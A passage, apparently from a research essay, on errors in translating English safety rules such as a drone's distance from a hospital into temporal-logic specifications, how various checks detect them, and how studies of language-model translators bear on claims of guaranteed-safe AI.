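| Some point | `on t → ∃ p ∈ H, 50 ≤ dist (x t) p` | Any that avoid the middle of the roof |
| Outbound | `on t ∧ outbound t → …` | Any that keep their distance until they have delivered |
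| Ten seconds | `∀ k : ℕ, on (10 * k) → …` | Any that are far enough away at every tenth second |

The subtraction version repeats the mistake in `stock_ok`, so the condition holds even on the roof.

Two engineers could produce the take-off version, where `h t` is the drone's height at time `t`. One assumes that the flight starts on the ground with the motors running. The other assumes that the drone is in the air whenever its motors are running. Both assumptions sound reasonable, but they contradict each other at time 0, so the theorem is vacuous.

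In the third version, "every point" has become "some point". The author may have turned "no part of the hospital is within 50 metres" into "not every part is within 50 metres". A drone above the east end of the roof satisfies this, because the west end is 80 metres away. The formula rules out only a patch of about 12 metres by 20 in the middle of the roof.

The outbound version leaves out the flight home, perhaps because its author was thinking of deliveries. The ten-second version restricts the drone's position only at checks ten seconds apart. The drone covers 200 metres between checks, and any straight path across the hospital and its 50-metre margin is shorter than 190 metres, so the drone can fly over the building without any check detecting it.

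All five are weakened statements, since each follows from the intended rule. A drone that keeps its distance satisfies all of them, so testing such a drone or trying to prove that it complies would not reveal the errors.

### What each method catches

An obvious test theorem is that a drone breaks the rule if it hovers over the middle of the roof for the whole outbound flight. This is false under the subtraction and take-off versions, so the test exposes both. The some-point version passes because the middle of the roof is the one place it forbids. The outbound and ten-second versions also pass. A test above the east end of the roof would have exposed the some-point version, but a tester has little reason to choose the east end over the middle.

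One quick test is to try to prove that the rule holds for every possible drone, whatever its controller does. Lean could prove this immediately for the subtraction version and could derive a contradiction from the assumptions of the take-off version. The other three versions restrict the drone a little, so the proof attempt fails and the test does not flag them.

Back-translation gives nearly the opposite result. "The distance minus 50 is at least zero" sounds right, but an attentive reader would notice that "some point of the hospital is at least 50 metres away", "during the outbound flight" and "at every tenth second" all differ from the original rule.

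| Version | Hovering test | Quick proof | Back-translation | Independent second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Take-off | Caught | Caught | Perhaps | Caught |
| Some point | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Outbound | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught, unless both omit the flight home |
| Ten seconds | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught, unless both sample time |

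The last column looks best because comparing two versions is easier here than in mathematics. For Erdős problem 7, proving that two rival statements were equivalent would have meant solving the problem. But a program can always decide whether two LTL formulas about a fixed list of events are equivalent and, if they are not, produce a sequence of events on which they differ. This requires the two translators to use the same names for events. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses AI judges instead of a formal comparison partly because its translators may name the same event differently.

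Comparing two versions of a specification will not reveal an error that both share. For example, two translators writing for a tool that works in discrete steps will both represent time as a series of samples.

One more kind of refutation does well on all five. A program searches for the flight that satisfies the formula and comes closest to the hospital, and shows it to a person. For the take-off version the search finds no flight at all. For the others it finds a drone above the roof, which anyone at the city council could recognise as wrong. (The simulator has to use steps much shorter than ten seconds, or it will share the error it is looking for.)

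The same search finds a fault in the faithful version. A drone flying towards the hospital at a height of 60 metres can switch off its motors 50 metres away. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for 3.5 seconds and travels 70 metres horizontally, so it hits the hospital without breaking the rule. The fault is in the city's English sentence, which the formula expresses accurately.

### Two errors in the world model

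Suppose the verifier takes the hospital's outline from a map that predates the hospital's new wing, which extends 30 metres towards the flight path. A drone that stays 50 metres from the old wall may pass 20 metres from the new one. Suppose also that nearby buildings reflect satellite signals and put the drone's reported position off by 15 metres. The drone can then report a distance of 50 metres when the true distance is 35.

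None of the methods in the table would catch either error, because they check what the formula requires of H and `x`, but not whether H matches the real hospital or `x` the real position. A second translator would receive the same map, and back-translation would produce the words "the hospital" regardless of which outline the computer had stored.

A limit of 95 metres would cover both errors, but only somebody who already suspected them would choose it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should carry monitors that check the world model's assumptions during the journey and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. A second position sensor on the drone could reveal the false reading. The missing hospital wing would be harder to detect, because the drone would need a camera and some way of recognising a hospital.

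Real drones depend on the same two inputs. The search-and-rescue drone used an annotated map and high-precision satellite positioning. *PEACE* (2026) puts a geometric check between a language model and a drone's autopilot. The check enforces a range of heights and a boundary around the take-off point. People can verify it without understanding the language model, but it can enforce the boundary only as accurately as the drone can measure its position.

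### Error rates for English requirements

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from seven software documents, five times each. They read all 450 formulas themselves. On the first attempt, the models' accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

About a quarter of the formulas were wrong, and many of the errors resemble the outbound version. One requirement permits a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition holds but did not forbid it when either does. A system that always permits the override would satisfy that formula. Another requirement allows the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. The models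 often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% of the translations were correct.

The most common fault that Newcomb and Ochoa recorded was missing logic, with 32 cases. In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement, an error that permits a false guarantee.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the translation of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into linear temporal logic (LTL). GPT-4o alone translated 49 correctly (43.8%). It identified 98.5% of the basic conditions, and most of its errors came from combining them. When the model filled in a tree of conditions and a fixed program turned the tree into LTL, accuracy rose to 88.4%. Engineers corrected the remaining 13 formulas within 10 minutes using a diagram of the tree. This shows that repairs are quick once somebody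 knows which formulas are wrong, but not that the engineers would have found them on their own.

The reference formulas in such studies can be doubtful. One of the aerospace requirements is to average the readings of two navigation modules unless the system switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. Ma and colleagues' reference formula uses "until", which in LTL requires one of these events to happen eventually. An aircraft that used both modules correctly forever, with no GPS, would violate the reference formula. They count GPT-4o's formula as an error, but it doesn't have this problem and seems at least as close to the English.

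A much larger test shows that the simplest automatic checks guarantee little. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a small model on requirements from 13 fields, rewarding formulas that parse and are neither contradictory nor always true. The model's outputs passed these checks 86.2% of the time but were equivalent to the reference only 27.8% of the time, so about a third of the formulas that passed were right. The checks would have caught the subtraction version of the drone rule but not the some-point version. In a sample of the errors that got through, 41% put an operator in the wrong place and 28% confused related operators, such as two kinds of "until". The reward did help, raising the share of outputs equivalent to the reference from 18.2% to 27.8%.

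*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether back-translation and repeated translation can distinguish correct STL formulas from wrong ones. GPT-5.2, given 20 examples, got 48% of the formulas wrong. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one; guessing would score 0.5. Back-translation scored 0.63 and agreement among five translations scored 0.66. Combining them raised the score to 0.71 because they miss different errors, as in the drone example. Even when repeated translations agreed, 37.5% of the formulas were wrong.

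The system can also return no answer. Its threshold is set so that, on average, at most 10% of all instructions lead to a formula that is both accepted and wrong. It then accepts 35% of the STL translations, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. With a translator trained for another language, the combined score was 0.92 and the system accepted 89%.

GPT-5.2's error rate in this test is nearly three times its rate on Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements. The tasks differ, and part of the gap arises because 114 instructions in the benchmark appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can match every reference.

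High scores on older tests are also misleading. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that these tests check only the logical structure, not whether the conditions refer to the right things. In *GinSign* (2025), an earlier system called Lang2LTL got the structure right in 100% of cases but the complete formula in only 39% to 74%, depending on the setting. GinSign's own method reached 93% to 98%. For the drone, a translator could correctly write "always far from the hospital" and still pick the wrong hospital or motor signal. *ReasonSTL* (2026) adds that most research leaves out units and numerical limits. If a translator read the 50 as feet, the drone could come within about 15 metres of the hospital.

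None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which made far fewer errors than GPT-5.2 on textbook mathematics. Their error rates on safety requirements are probably lower too, but a dropped exception or an unstated unit poses a different kind of difficulty from a theorem in topology.

### Asking people about cases

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, write a specification by comparing rival versions of it. A person first labels a few sequences of events as acceptable or not. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels, picks two that classify some sequence differently, and has the person label that sequence. Each new label eliminates at least one formula and often many. The program stops when all the remaining formulas classify every sequence the same way.

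In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the program shows the person the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" for approval. The person, who never has to read a formula, rejects it, which eliminates the formula that only requires a delivery at some later time.

The program identified all 36 test specifications when it compared every rival among up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions, or 2.5 when the questions were limited to sequences that could occur in a given environment. Limiting the questions this way is risky if the model of the environment is wrong, because no question will cover a situation that the model wrongly excludes.

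The "person" in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly, whereas real people hesitate and make mistakes. The method also works only if the right formula is among the candidates. If nobody lists the flight home as an event, no question will be about it.

There is good evidence that people do badly when they have to read the formulas instead. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules for a team of robots in a game of capture the flag. For each set of rules, the participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed them would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time. When the rules allowed a loss, the participants were usually wrong, because they tended to approve whatever they saw. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were also overconfident. Rewriting the formulas in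 English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, which is a bad sign for back-translation when a person has to do the comparison.

### The claims of guaranteed-safe AI

The proposals for guaranteed-safe AI include several claims about specifications that this evidence can test.

| Claim | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can suggest specifications | Supported with conditions | Most first drafts are right, but many omit a case or an exception |
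| AI can criticise specifications | Supported with conditions | AI auditors find errors that specialists missed, but also raise many false alarms |
| AI can find cases on which two specifications differ | Supported | Programs already do this for temporal logic |
| Outsiders can audit a specification because it is explicit | Contradicted, if they only read it | People approve faulty rules more often than not |
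| People can audit an AI-written specification part by part | Supported with conditions | Sound parts can contradict each other |
| A proved and useful translation is a correct one | Contradicted for proof, untested for usefulness | Weakened statements are easier to prove |
| Some valuable safety properties need no complex specification | Supported with conditions | Such rules are short, but people still get them wrong |
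| Progress in AI will make good specifications easier to create | Supported with conditions | Translation has improved greatly, but people still have to decide what they want |

The claim about differing cases holds up best, and it makes up for some of the weakness of the claim about outside auditors. A regulator who can't tell whether a formula is right can still object to a specific case, such as a drone above a hospital roof. Explicit specifications therefore do help with oversight, because a program can extract such cases from them but not from a company's unwritten intentions.

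The take-off version shows why auditing a specification part by part is not enough. A satisfiability check on all the assumptions together would find the contradiction in seconds. Auditors should always run this check, but it can't detect other kinds of errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues list properties that they consider within easy reach, such as AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted area. The drone rule is of this type. It fits on one line, but it still required decisions about height and about what happens when the motors stop. Such rules are easy to write and, perhaps more importantly, easy to test.

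The claim about proof fares worst, since a prover would quickly prove the subtraction version for any controller at all.

### Where AI widens the gap and where it narrows it

AI translation widens the specification gap when it produces statements faster than anyone examines them. Suppose that a company's engineers used to formalize 20 rules by hand and got 20% of them wrong. That made 4 wrong rules. With AI, they formalize 2,000 rules and only 1% are wrong, which makes 20. The translator is far better than the engineers were, but the system now depends on five times as many mistakes, and it is less likely that a person has read any of them. (These numbers are illustrative.)

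The remaining errors also look more plausible than the broken code and tautologies that weak translators produce. For example, a formula that omits the flight home passes every automatic check that doesn't compare it with the original intention.

But checking also takes less work with AI. If an AI auditor finds 90% of the 20 wrong rules, 2 remain, fewer than the engineers left. If it shares the translator's misreading of 10 of them, it misses those 10, and if it finds 90% of the rest, 11 remain. Whether the gap widens or narrows can therefore depend more on the auditor's independence than on the translator's accuracy.

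Three kinds of checking benefit most from automation. The first is searching for the worst flight the specification permits, which takes little effort and produces a case that a person can judge quickly. The second is comparing rival versions of the specification. These used to require a second team of specialists, but a company can now commission ten, preferably from different models and from people who read the requirement separately. The third is repeated review. Few human reviewers would reread 2,000 rules each time the city updated its map, but a program can rerun every test and search overnight.

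AI can already narrow the specification gap for short rules about events and quantities that people can picture, as long as somebody answers the questions it raises. But people may disagree about the answers for requirements such as "do no harm", and better translation won't settle their disagreement.

At Roy and Huang's average of about 16 labelled examples per rule, 2,000 rules would require some 32,000 answers. If each took half a minute, one person would need nearly seven working weeks. That is a reasonable amount of work for a system that many people's safety depends on, but a company in a hurry could have another AI model give the answers instead, and then once again nobody would have checked the rules.
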